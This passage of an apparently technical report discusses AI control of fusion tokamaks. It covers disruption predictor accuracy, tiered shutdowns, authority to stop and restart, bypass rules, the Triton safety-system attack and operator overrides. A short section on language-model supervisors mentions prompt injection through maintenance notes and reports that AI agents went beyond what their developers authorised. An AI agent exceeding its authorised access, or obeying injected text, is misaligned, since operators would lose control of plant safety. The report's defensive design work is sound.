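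The F1 score combines the share of disruptions caught with the share of alarms that were useful. A predictor that caught half the disruptions and had half its alarms prove useful would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. The best average scores were 0.78 on EAST, 0.38 on DIII-D and 0.31 on C-Mod. On DIII-D, three training runs of the best design, which differed only in their random starting values, scored 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61. An assessor should therefore approve one particular trained model with its threshold, because results for the design in general are weak evidence of how the copy in the plant will perform.

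Some of the difficulty comes from the plasma itself. On C-Mod, the best-performing neural design separated disruptive pulses from safe ones more successfully when it had to give only 10 milliseconds of warning. This suggests that signs of a disruption often appear late on that machine, and better software cannot detect them before they appear.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a complete chain from sensors to gas valve in *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus*. They trained a network on eight signals from 802 pulses and tested it on later ones. The network caught 42 of 51 disruptions at least 15 milliseconds ahead and raised false alarms in 18 of 109 other pulses. The chain responded in less than a millisecond. Testing on later pulses is the right choice for an assessor because a machine's condition changes over time. The team notes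 that mixing old and new pulses at random tends to give more favourable figures.

A new plant will have no disruption data of its own for training a predictor, and its owners will not want to cause disruptions to collect it. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, tried to avoid the need for such data by training a predictor on EAST and applying it to J-TEXT, which is about half the size. On EAST, the predictor caught 91% of disruptions and raised false alarms in 9% of non-disruptive samples. Applied unchanged to J-TEXT, it caught 79% but raised false alarms in 56% of non-disruptive pulses. After the team added simulated J-TEXT signals, adjusted to resemble real measurements, false alarms fell to 45%, but the share of disruptions caught also fell, to 69%.

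The final predictor classified 57% of the 1,596 J-TEXT pulses correctly. A predictor that never raised an alarm would have been useless, yet it would have classified 81% correctly, because 1,300 of the pulses did not disrupt. An assessor can therefore learn very little from a single accuracy figure. On this evidence, a predictor from another machine is not ready to protect a new plant from its first pulse onward.

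### False alarms on an example plant

Suppose an example plant runs 3,000 pulses a year and a disruption starts to develop in 30 of them, which matches the 30 demands a year in the earlier illustration. Its predictor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 2,970 pulses. Each year it catches 28.5 disruptions, misses 1.5 and causes about 149 needless shutdowns, so 84% of the shutdowns it triggers are needless. The table applies the measured rates to the same plant.

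| Rates taken from | Disruptions missed a year | Needless shutdowns a year | Needless share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example predictor (95% and 5%) | 1.5 | 149 | 84% |
| EAST, by Liu and colleagues | 2.7 | 267 | 91% |
| EXL-50U, by Zhou and colleagues | 5.3 | 490 | 95% |
| J-TEXT, trained on EAST | 9.3 | About 1,340 | 98% |

These comparisons are rough, and a plant that repeats one well-known pulse might well see fewer false alarms than an experiment that keeps changing its plasma. But when only 1% of pulses are in trouble, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than genuine ones. The example plant would need a false-alarm rate below about 1% for most of its trips to be justified.

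The operating time lost depends on what an alarm triggers. Assume, again for illustration, that a pellet injection stops the plant for a day of inspection, a fast ramp-down stops it for an hour, and an unmitigated disruption stops it for 60 days. If every alarm triggers a pellet injection, the plant loses 177 days to the 177 trips and another 90 to missed disruptions, or nearly three-quarters of the year. If every alarm leads to a successful ramp-down, it loses about a week to the trips and still loses 90 days to missed disruptions.

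Needless ramp-downs can themselves cause disruptions. Every pulse must ramp down eventually, but a hurried ramp-down is more likely to fail than a planned one. If the difference were only 2 percentage points, 149 needless ramp-downs a year would cause about three extra disruptions, twice as many as the predictor misses.

A developer would probably gain more by running the plasma further from its limits, which would reduce output somewhat, than by refining the predictor. To meet the earlier illustrative target of 0.1 damaging events a year without help from another layer, the predictor would have to catch 99.7% of the 30 developing disruptions, which is not realistic. If a plant had only two developing disruptions a year, catching 95% would be enough.

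### Choosing a stop by the time left

The control system should choose the gentlest stop that it can finish in time. A stop is available only if

*t*(left) > *t*(detect) + *t*(command) + *t*(stop) + margin.

For a machine like SPARC, an illustrative order would be:

1. **More than 15 seconds left:** try to steer the plasma back to its normal course, and begin a normal ramp-down if that fails.
2. **Between 3 and 15 seconds:** start a fast ramp-down from the checked library.
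3. **Between 50 milliseconds and 3 seconds:** start the fast ramp-down anyway, because any reduction in current lowers the eventual load. Arm the pellets, and fire them if the plasma leaves the range from which the fallback controller can recover it.
4. **Less than 50 milliseconds, or vertical control already lost:** fire the pellets at once.
5. **Disruption already under way:** fire the pellets if tests have shown that a late injection still helps, and switch off the heating.

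A failing magnet or a coolant leak sets its own deadline, and its protection acts at that deadline whatever stage the ramp-down has reached.

There is a gap in the third range. Koshizuka and Yaguchi note that a ramp-down needs much more warning than mitigation, but their tests required at most 300 milliseconds. On a large machine, that is enough time for pellets but far too little for a ramp-down. The early alarms will therefore have to come mostly from equipment faults and slow drifts in density or temperature, for which engineers can estimate the time left. A single risk score cannot serve both ramp-down and mitigation, so the plant needs one alarm for trouble within seconds and another for trouble within tens of milliseconds, each with its own threshold.

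### Defaults when equipment fails

The system also needs a prepared response in case it loses the equipment that choice depends on. The following defaults would suit a tokamak at full current.

| What is lost | Default action |
|---|---|
| One of several duplicate sensors | Continue on the others; ramp down if one more failure would leave the plasma's position unknown |
| All reliable measurements of position | Fire the pellets, because no controller can carry out a ramp-down |
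| The disruption predictor | Keep simple threshold alarms in service and begin a normal ramp-down |
| The AI controller's computer | Fallback controller takes over and ramps down |
| All plasma control computers | Interlock system fires the pellets |
| Some heating power | Ramp down on a schedule prepared for that loss |
| Grid power | Fast ramp-down on stored energy; fire the pellets if the store cannot last |
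| Link to the control room | Local systems finish with a normal ramp-down and do not restart |
| Link between controller and coil supplies | Switch to a second link; fire the pellets if that fails too |

The plant should apply these rules only when the plasma current is high enough that a disruption would seriously damage the machine. At lower currents, switching everything off is acceptable and is the best default because it is the simplest.

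Missing data are easier to handle than wrong data. Rousseau, Jackson and colleagues (2026) report in *TOKAMARK* that some pulses in the archive of MAST, the predecessor of MAST Upgrade, lack whole signals, and that other signals have gaps. They also warn that learned models may fail silently outside the conditions they were trained on. A default shutdown that waits for the AI to report low confidence could therefore come too late. Disagreement between two independent measurements of the plasma's position would be a safer trigger.

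The shutdown depends on stored energy as much as on control logic. The pellet system needs its own gas pressure, electricity and trigger circuit, since a power cut may be the reason for using it. The coil power supplies need enough stored energy to complete a fast ramp-down, which on a SPARC-like machine means at least several seconds at high power. The pellets should fire only if two of three independent channels agree. Otherwise, a missing signal from one computer with a broken network card could cause a disruption in a healthy plasma.

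## Deciding who can stop the plant and who can restart it

A shutdown protects the machine only if a person or system has the authority to order it and nobody can cancel it for a bad reason. The plant's owner has to assign that authority before the first pulse. As a general rule, any party should be allowed to stop the plant, but the AI should not be allowed to prevent a stop, change a trip setting or clear a trip. After a trip, the protective system blocks operation until someone resets it.

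### A procedure and its result

1. List every kind of stop, from a normal ramp-down to firing the pellets, and everyone and everything that might want to order, delay or reverse one.
2. For each party and each power, compare the harm if the party uses the power wrongly with the harm if it lacks the power when needed.
3. Grant the power only if lacking it would be worse.
4. Name a post-holder and a deputy for every shift. Settle conflicts in advance by letting an order to stop beat an order to continue.
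5. Enforce each refusal with equipment, so that a party without a power also has no wire, password or network route for using it.
6. Before operation, and after every relevant change, have testers attempt each forbidden action on the real equipment.

For a tokamak with an AI controller, the procedure might produce the table below. "Restart" means the first pulse after an unplanned stop, since a plant that runs thousands of pulses a year can begin routine ones automatically. National law may determine some entries for the grid operator and the regulator.

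| Party | Order a stop | Delay a stop | Bypass a protection | Reset a trip | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI controller | Yes, by ramp-down; cannot withdraw the order | No | No | No | No |
| Interlock system | Yes, any kind | Only by its preset countdown | No | No | No, but can block one |
| Safety system | Yes, any kind | No | No | No | No, but can block one |
| Operator | Yes, any kind | Planned stops only | Yes, with a second person's approval and a time limit | Yes, after checking the machine | After minor, explained stops; otherwise the plant manager decides |
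| Radiation safety officer | Yes, any kind | No | No, but can refuse one | No, but must agree after a radiation trip | No, but must agree after a radiation trip or the officer's own stop |
| Grid operator | Yes, through the plant operator | Can ask to postpone a planned stop | No | No | No, but decides when the plant may reconnect |
| Regulator | Yes, by legal order | No | No, but can set limits in the licence | No | No, but must consent after a serious accident or its own order |

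### Why the AI may stop the plant but not keep it running

A countdown like ITER's gives an AI controller time to act before a stop but does not let it extend that time. This provides most of the benefit of letting the AI delay a stop, at less risk. A delay can help because the AI may assess the plasma more accurately than a simple trip does, and a trip can damage a plasma-facing wall that the AI was about to protect. However, if the AI's assessment is wrong, its decision to delay will probably be wrong too, because both depend on the same model and sensors.

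Changing a trip setting amounts to the same power, since a limit set high enough never trips.

The AI's power to order a stop has a cost, because needless stops lose output and wear out the machine. Take the earlier illustrative figures, in which a fast ramp-down costs an hour, an unmitigated disruption costs 60 days, and hurrying adds 2 percentage points to the risk of disruption. If the pellets mitigated none of those extra disruptions, each needless stop would cost on average

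1 + 0.02 × 1,440 ≈ 30 hours.

A prevented disruption saves 1,440 hours, so letting the AI stop the plant is worthwhile if it orders fewer than about 48 needless stops for each disruption it prevents. An AI using the example predictor would order about 5, and one using a predictor with the rates measured on EXL-50U would order about 20. With the predictor trained on EAST and moved to J-TEXT, the AI would order about 65 and lose more hours than it saved.

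The wear from needless stops depends on whether the plant runs in pulses or continuously. In a plant with 3,000 pulses a year, making up for 149 needless stops would add at most 5% to the number of heating and cooling cycles. In a continuous plant designed for 20 stops a year, 149 would be more than seven times the planned number. The AI's order should therefore start only a ramp-down. Pellets and magnet discharges put more load on the machine, so they should need confirmation from independent sensors. If the AI still orders too many stops, staff should take it out of service rather than raise its alarm threshold to save output, which would keep a poor controller running with less protection.

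### When the grid needs the power

If the AI orders a ramp-down on a cold evening when electricity is short, the grid operator has a serious reason to want a delay, because a blackout can endanger people. But a tokamak can disrupt with only milliseconds of warning, so the grid needs enough reserve to withstand its sudden loss regardless of who can delay a ramp-down. A plant of ARC's size would supply about 400 megawatts, less than half the output of a typical large fission reactor. Delaying a justified stop could also leave the grid without the plant's output for 60 days instead of an hour.

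Several plants running the same AI software are a harder case. The same software error could shut down five plants of that size during a grid disturbance, and the grid would lose 2,000 megawatts at once. Owners can reduce this risk by updating the software at different times, and the grid operator can count the plants as a single possible loss when planning reserves. Neither measure requires keeping a plant running when a protective system signals a shutdown.

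Planned stops are different because they leave time for discussion. If a pump will need repair within a week, the grid operator can reasonably ask the plant operator to wait until the weekend. The AI should report such faults to the plant operator and leave the timing to people.

### The radiation safety officer

American practice already lets someone outside the production team stop work. The NRC's February 2026 draft guidance for fusion machines, *Consolidated Guidance About Materials Licenses*, states that the radiation safety officer should have independent authority to stop operations considered unsafe. The guidance accompanies the NRC's proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). It is not binding, and applicants may propose other methods.

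The draft is more forceful about the officer's duties, which typically include immediately stopping any unsafe activity that threatens public health, safety or property. In its model letter of appointment, the chief executive gives the officer authority to shut down operations when justified to maintain radiation safety. The officer must tell management if staff do not cooperate, and may raise issues with the NRC at any time. The licence names the officer, and the owner must have it amended to appoint someone else.

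A plant that runs day and night would need more than this. One officer cannot be present on every shift, so deputies need the same power to stop the plant, which the draft allows. The officer also needs a hardwired control that works without the AI or the operator's computer. The model letter does not mention restarting, but the power to stop the plant would be nearly worthless if the operator could restart it as soon as the officer left. The table therefore requires the officer's agreement to a restart.

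The draft also asks tokamak owners to show that the magnets will power down in an emergency and end fusion. To avoid a disruption at full current, the officer's control should start a ramp-down, or fire the pellets if people are in immediate danger, before any magnet discharge.

### Reset and restart

An accident at J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator complex that fires protons at targets, shows how a correct automatic stop can fail to protect people. On 23 May 2013 a magnet power supply malfunctioned, and 20 trillion protons hit a gold target in 5 milliseconds. According to Koseki and Hasegawa's *Present Status of J-PARC*, 30 trillion would normally have arrived over 2 seconds. Part of the target melted and released radioactive material.

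The protection system stopped the accelerator. According to the accident report published by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, the shift staff then checked every signal that had registered a fault, found nothing wrong with the devices that had sent those signals, and reset the system. It did not occur to them that the target might be damaged. The shift leader then fired a single test shot. The Japan Times' *J-PARC leak signals poor sense of crisis* (2013) puts the restart 13 minutes after the alarm.

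Work continued through several more stops that day as radiation rose, and at 3:15 p.m. staff turned on a ventilator that released material outside, according to Physics Today's *Japanese physics lab ignores radiation leak* (2013). Koseki and Hasegawa report that 34 workers received doses of 0.1 to 1.7 millisieverts, all below the legal limit. The experimental hall did not resume work for users until April 2015.

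The staff had checked whether the sensors worked, but not what the event had done to the machine. A tokamak crew could make the same mistake after a disruption, because every trip signal may reset normally even if a wall tile has melted or a cooling pipe has cracked. Before a reset, someone should compare the recorded heat and force with the machine's limits and inspect any part where they were exceeded.

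*Recovery from the great earthquake in 2011 and a radioactive material leak* (Bessho, 2022) describes an "alert status" that J-PARC later introduced between normal operation and an emergency. Staff may use the normal recovery procedure only for minor trouble with a known cause. After any other abnormal stop, the facility manager gathers the relevant people to analyse the situation before recovery begins. The table divides work between the operator and the plant manager in the same way.

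AI-ordered stops fit this division poorly, because a neural network's false alarm may have no identifiable cause. The example plant would have about three false alarms a week, and a manager who reviewed every one would soon approve restarts by habit. A workable compromise is to let the operator restart the plant if independent measurements show that the plasma and the loads stayed within normal limits, and to review the alarms weekly.

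The AI should not be able to reset or restart the plant, even after a stop that it triggered needlessly. At J-PARC, people took 13 minutes to repeat a mistake, but software could clear a trip in milliseconds and keep trying to restart a damaged machine.

J-PARC also had to change what its equipment could stop and how quickly. Koseki and Naito (2014), in *Radioactive Material Leak at the Hadron Experimental Facility of J-PARC*, report that an abnormal current in the faulty supply had produced only a warning. It now triggers a beam stop and shuts down the supply. The shutdown used to take more than 6 milliseconds, longer than the accidental pulse, and now takes less than 1. Engineers also cut the supply's maximum current from 340 to 120 amperes, which is enough for routine use. An owner should settle such limits at the design stage, because assigning authority to stop the plant does not help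 if the protective system can only issue a warning.

### Bypasses, and the Triton attack

Maintenance staff sometimes have to bypass a protection, for instance to replace a sensor without causing a trip. The danger is that they forget to remove the bypass afterwards. In the earlier illustrative plant, the fallback controller faces 30 demands a year and fails on 1 in 20 of them, so without its interlock system the plant would suffer 1.5 damaging events a year. At that rate, a forgotten bypass of the whole interlock system would use up the year's allowance of 0.1 events in about 24 days, even if the two layers had no common cause of failure.

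A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East exploited a setting on the plant's Triconex safety controllers, which were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. Each controller had a key switch with a "program" position that allowed changes to its software. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security company Dragos, reports that the switch was in that position during the attack and that the safety system was connected to the operations network, against recommended practice.

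The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the attack route. The attackers, whom the US government has linked to a Russian state research institute, entered the plant's computer networks and moved through the operations network to the safety controllers. There they installed the Triton malware, which gave them complete remote control of the safety system. Bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut itself down. An investigation of the shutdown uncovered the attack. Without the bugs, the controllers might have still appeared normal while being unable to stop the plant.

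The attack is a strong reason to keep the shutdown path off every shared network. An AI controller makes this more important, because its computer reads data from most of the plant and may need outside connections for retraining. The FBI recommends an isolated safety network, one-way gateways for any data that leave it, and engineering workstations that connect to nothing else. In a fusion plant, the AI's order to stop should travel on a dedicated wire that can carry no other message. An attacker who took over the AI could then use that wire to cause needless ramp-downs, but could not reprogram the protection system.

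The same advice covers keys: staff should control and audit them, and operators' screens should show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. A fusion plant could build its bypass rules on that:

- Each bypass needs its own physical key, and the plant cannot start a pulse unless every key is back in its rack.
- A second person, who is not doing the maintenance, approves the bypass and its time limit.
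- An alarm stays on the operator's screen throughout. If the time runs out during a pulse, the plant ramps down.
- Before returning the key, staff feed in a false fault signal and confirm that the protection trips.
- The AI receives the status of every bypass but has no means of requesting or applying one.

Physical keys prevent bypasses from a remote control room, but this is a minor drawback because someone usually has to be on site for the maintenance. Some protections should have no bypass at all while they are needed. In its draft, for example, the NRC asks owners to verify that an operator cannot command the computer to override the system that keeps people out of dangerous areas.

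### Language-model agents as supervisors

Some developers want AI to supervise the plant as well as steer the plasma. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply, and an agent built on one can also use software tools to carry out a task. EnableFusion (2026), a fusion software company, has announced a white paper that proposes a language-model interface, a group of cooperating agents and a plant simulator. An operator would enter a goal, and the AI would plan the pulse and control it. The announcement is not evidence that such designs work.

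*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance from CISA in the United States, ASD's ACSC in Australia and other government agencies, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. One reason is that they can invent plausible but false information. They are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads. In a fusion plant, that text could be a maintenance note or a supplier's manual.

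A supervising agent should therefore have only the powers in the AI controller's row of the table. It would most likely gain more by working through an operator's account, which would let it reset trips and restart the plant. It needs its own account, and the guidance likewise recommends logging AI actions under a separate identity. An agent could also affect a restart indirectly by writing the summary that persuades a manager to approve it. The manager should see the original measurements and hear from someone who has inspected the machine.

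In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. Instructing an agent not to touch the interlock system is therefore not enough, and the agent's computer should have no password, network route or wire that would give it access.

The guidance also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI standing access to that network. An agent working on the exported data could still search logs, explain alarms and draft maintenance plans. To change anything in the plant, it would have to ask a person, who should enter the command separately rather than click to approve the agent's version.

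## What human operators can override, and how fast

A focused operator can respond "on the order of seconds", according to Andy Rothstein, one of PACMAN's lead authors, quoted in SciTechDaily. PACMAN typically completes a control cycle in about 20 milliseconds, so it would issue about 100 sets of commands before an operator who needs two seconds could react. Nobody can approve or veto individual commands at that speed. People can still overrule an AI controller, but only through decisions that take effect more slowly.

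### The decisions that remain

People control DIII-D mainly by choosing settings before each pulse. PACMAN users set the targets and how strongly the Alfvén controller reacts, and they can switch controllers on or off for different phases of a pulse. Afterwards, physicists examine the results and adjust the controllers for the next run. This works because a DIII-D pulse lasts only seconds. Operators of a plant that burns for hours can't wait until the burn ends to make adjustments, so they need ways to intervene while it is running.

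Human operators are still well suited to five kinds of decision: setting goals, permitting a start, changing the operating mode, ending a pulse early and restarting after an unplanned stop. The displays, controls and authority operators need for each decision depend on the time available.

| Time available | Decisions | Display | Control | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a second | None during the event; people set limits and thresholds in advance | Which system acted, and why | None; automatic protection acts | Engineers who approve the settings before operation |
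| Seconds to minutes | End the pulse, hand over to the fallback controller, hold the present power | Time left, independent measurements, stops still possible | One hardwired button for each action, with no menus | The operator on duty, alone |
| Hours | Set goals, permit a start, return the AI to service, restart | Full records, trends and inspection results | A workstation that requires a second person's approval | The operator or plant manager, according to the decision |

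Decisions in the middle row are the hardest to design for, because an operator may have time to press a button but not to understand the fault.

### How long nuclear practice gives an operator

A safety case credits an operator's action when its argument depends on that action succeeding. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects nuclear plants to manage for about 30 minutes without one. In ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the clock starts when the plant indicates to the operator that protection is needed. The operator's action counts only if

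*t*(last) > max(30 minutes, *t*(diagnose)) + *t*(act),

where *t*(last) is the latest moment at which protection can start and still work, *t*(diagnose) is a cautious estimate of the time to notice the fault, understand it and plan a response, and *t*(act) is the time to carry out the response. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives similar example figures of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

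ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute rule is not based on a systematic study of how long operators need. The rule is meant to make designers provide enough automatic protection, on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins. ONR accepts realistic estimates of response time in probabilistic risk calculations, and accepts that a shorter time may be reasonable for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who is already controlling a load and sees a clear fault only has to stop the crane. A fusion operator with a single stop button is in a similar position when the fault is obvious, but not when two instruments disagree.

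American engineers have had a standard for choosing between an operator and automatic protection since at least 1984. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the 1984 edition gave simple timing requirements for making this choice early in design. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track the times for manual actions.

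The NRC considered setting its own criterion. In a 1982 assessment, described in *Item B-17*, it assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 actions in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. These were working assumptions in an analysis with very large uncertainties. The agency eventually closed the question without new requirements because it concluded that better training, better emergency procedures and plant-by-plant risk studies had dealt with the concern.

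There appears to be no published equivalent for fusion. ITER's accident analyses come closest. *MELCOR 1.8.2 Analyses in Support of ITER's RPrS* (Merrill, 2008) assumes that when a cooling pipe breaks outside the vessel, an automatic system ends the plasma three seconds after detecting the fault, and the vault containing the cooling equipment closes within 30 seconds after excess pressure is detected. Another ITER analysis, of air leaking into the chamber around the cold magnets, assumes that operators reverse the leak after 24 hours. ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001) includes loss of plasma control among 25 reference events and estimates that radioactive releases stay below the project's guidelines in all of them.

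A fusion developer could therefore probably adopt the 30-minute rule for protecting the public at little extra cost. British law does not place fusion plants under ONR's licensing, so the rule would be a voluntary benchmark. It cannot help protect the machine, which a disruption can damage within milliseconds. For slower faults, the developer should measure how long operators take in a realistic simulator and compare that with the time the plasma allows. *ATIM* (2026) presents a model that could reduce this work by predicting operators' action times from measurable features of their screens. The model was calibrated in a digital fission control room, so it would need new data from fusion operators.

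### Supervising a controller that rarely fails

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. The operator has to monitor a system that rarely fails, which is hard to do well for long, and take over when it does fail, using skills that have faded from disuse. If the computer was installed because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator also cannot check its decisions as it makes them. This last point applies fully to PACMAN, although Bainbridge was writing about conventional process control.

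Later experiments support much of her argument. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been consistently reliable were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation had varied in reliability. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. Performance during failures worsened most when the automation went beyond analysing information and chose what to do.

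Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying largely intact, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position or recognising instrument failures. Early evidence from medicine suggests that AI assistance can also erode skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors at four Polish centres detected precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22% of those performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The pilot study is more relevant to fusion because nobody can steer a tokamak plasma by hand, and the skill operators must keep is judging which instruments are reliable.

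Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its speed probes, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute of the disconnection, but the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after it. In its 2012 report, France's accident investigation bureau found that the crew never recognised the stall, and cited a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude and warnings that were hard to interpret. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to accept as valid, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. A plasma alarm should therefore never clear just because its sensor has stopped giving usable readings.

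In March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. The software warned the safety driver only about 0.2 seconds before impact. The board concluded that the probable cause was that the driver was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one, and it relied on that person to catch the software's errors without checking that they could.

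### When an override helps and when it adds risk

A human override is most valuable when the operator has information that the sensors don't provide. An operator may hear from a technician that an instrument was recalibrated that morning, or see smoke on a camera that no controller uses. Automatic protection also sometimes fails, as it did at Salem, where an operator tripped the reactor by hand. AI controllers can fail silently, which is another reason to keep a human override.

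The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 shows the danger of a mistaken override. According to Waganer and colleagues, the operators did not realise that steam had formed in the cooling system. They feared over-pressurising it, so they switched off pumps that were still cooling the core, and fuel melted. *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (2020) explains that a relief valve had stuck open, but its panel light indicated only that the valve's electrical actuator had lost power. The operators took more than two hours to close a second valve that blocked the leak. They had already corrected a different problem within eight minutes, by opening valves that had been closed in the backup feedwater supply.

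Operators' intuition may be even less reliable with a burning plasma. In simulations of one European power plant design, a sudden loss of external heating cooled the plasma but also improved its confinement, and fusion power settled at a higher level. Parts of the surrounding blanket passed their temperature limits in under 10 seconds. An operator who cut the heating to calm such a plasma could make matters worse. The result depends on the confinement model, so another design might behave differently. It is still a good reason to give operators complete, prepared actions rather than separate switches for heating and fuel.

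The NRC's assumed failure rates show how much depends on what the override can do. Suppose automatic protection fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and a stressed operator errs 1 time in 100. If the operator can only add a stop that the protection missed, and has time to do so, both fail together on about 1 demand in a million. If the operator can also cancel a correct stop, and wrongly does so on 1 demand in 100, protection fails on about 1 demand in 100. The same person makes the plant 100 times safer in one arrangement and 100 times less safe in the other. (The sum assumes that the two failures are independent.)

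People should therefore decide goals, starts, restarts and the AI's return to service, because these decisions allow time to think and delaying them does little harm. They should also be able to end a pulse early, but not to cancel a protective action or adjust the coils during a fast instability. ONR has a similar rule for nuclear plants. Operators may start safety functions but may not negate a correct one, and they must remain free to act if a safety system fails.

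### A doubtful density reading

An illustrative plant runs at a Greenwald fraction of 0.80 at full power. The grid operator asks it to reduce output by a fifth over ten minutes, and the AI begins to lower the density. After six minutes, fusion power has fallen to 88% of its full value and the fraction to 0.75, as planned. Then, over a few seconds, the density reading from the laser interferometer drops to a Greenwald fraction of 0.65, and the AI responds by adding gas.

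The operator doubts the reading because the neutron counters still show 88% of full power. At a steady temperature, power varies with the square of density, so a density fraction of 0.65 would mean about 66%. If the counters are right, the AI is pushing the density up towards a disruption.

The monitor will hand control to the fallback controller if the fraction reaches 0.90. The plant's fuelling limits allow the fraction to rise by at most 0.0025 a second, so if the true value is 0.75, at least 60 seconds remain before the handover. The same calculation from the faulty reading would give 100 seconds. The display should therefore show the shortest time given by any independent measurement, and the monitor should calculate it rather than the AI, which may be relying on the faulty reading.

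| On the display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Time left | 60 seconds, from the neutron counters; interferometer disagrees |
| Gas flow | Measured flow, rising |
| Fallback controller | Ready; does not use the interferometer |
| Hold present power on fallback | Available |
| Normal ramp-down | Available for another 40 seconds |
| Fast ramp-down | Available for another 50 seconds |
| Pellets | Available throughout |

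The two ramp-down times allow 15 and 5 seconds for the ramp-down itself, with 5 seconds of margin. The display removes each option when too little time remains to complete it. It shows the measured gas flow rather than the command sent to the valve, to avoid repeating the mistake made with the panel light at Three Mile Island. The line about the fallback controller's sensors matters most, because switching controllers would be pointless if both relied on the same interferometer.

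If the operator takes 10 seconds to notice the problem, 15 to compare the instruments and 2 to press the hold button, the fallback takes over with 33 seconds to spare. It stops the extra gas and holds the plasma at 88%. The plant can still meet the grid's request by sending some steam past the turbine. If the interferometer turns out to be right, the plant loses little more than the time spent checking it. If the operator does nothing, the monitor, which has its own density measurement, switches to the fallback at 0.90, and the fallback ramps the plasma down. The safety case therefore doesn't need to take credit for the operator's action, though the override can still avoid an unnecessary shutdown.

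The operator cannot type in a corrected density or raise the 0.90 limit, because either action would let one person's misreading defeat both the monitor and the AI.

### Staffing, remote control rooms and drills

Future crews will spend far more time watching plasmas than today's do. *How to operate a tokamak* (Belonohy, 2026) puts plasma time on current devices at up to 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. The design requirement for DEMO, Europe's planned demonstration plant, is 30%, or about 2,600 hours. With five crews, each would be on duty for about 520 of those hours, mostly watching a controller that is working properly.

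The first plants should have two operators in the control room at all times, even though one could press every button in the density scenario. One would watch the plasma and the other the rest of the plant, and they could swap every half-hour or so to help them stay attentive. After Three Mile Island, American fission plants added a technical adviser to each shift to help operators interpret unusual conditions. A fusion plant could instead have a plasma specialist on call, but only for decisions that can wait for a reply. If each operator works about 36 hours a week, staffing one post around the clock takes five people, so two posts take ten, plus cover for leave and training.

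A remote control room adds a network delay of a fraction of a second, which is too short to matter for these overrides. The number of plants per operator matters much more. If a grid disturbance caused the same density problem at five plants and one operator needed 27 seconds for each, the fifth would wait 108 seconds before the operator looked at it, exceeding its 60-second limit. Remote operators also cannot walk to a stuck valve. When a nuclear plant's control room orders work elsewhere in the plant, ONR expects the analysis to allow 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the work itself. If the nearest technician is 90 minutes away and the job takes 20 minutes, the total is at least 2 hours and 20 minutes. ONR also expects operators to be able to monitor safety and take any necessary action during faults and accidents, so a remote room would need at least one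 independent backup link.

Operators can practise most overrides only in a simulator, because a real plant will rarely need them. Rimini proposes a whole-plant simulator that produces random faults in both the equipment and the plasma, and that trains engineers and physicists together. She also points to the table-top exercises at MAST Upgrade, in which staff talk through an event, and favours more formal certification. For an AI-controlled plant, the drills should include false readings and an unavailable fallback controller. They should also include cases where the AI is right and operators should leave it alone, because crews would otherwise learn to override it at every surprise.

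Trainers should record how long each crew takes to notice, decide and act, and base the allowed times on the slow crews rather than the average. They should also check that the screens and written procedures use the same terms. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) identifies mismatches of meaning between the two as a central source of human-factor risk, though it relies on a modest number of reported events.

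Drills are better at measuring speed than at proving reliability. Showing with 95% confidence that operators fail less than once in 100 attempts takes about 300 drills without a failure, or five years at 60 drills a year. Frequent software updates make this harder. Rothstein told SciTechDaily that his team could install a model one week and a retrained one the next, which is useful on an experiment. In a power plant, an operator's sense of how the AI normally behaves would be out of date after each change, so crews should drill with every new version before it controls the plasma.

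## Testing an AI controller before it is given control

Before a crew drills with a new version of an AI controller, the developer has to find out whether that version works. The six steps below can help. The developer should follow them in order, because a failure in a simulation wastes only computer time, but a failure in a live trial may ruin a wall tile.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
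|---|---|---|
| State the operating domain | Where the developer claims the controller works | Whether the claim is true |
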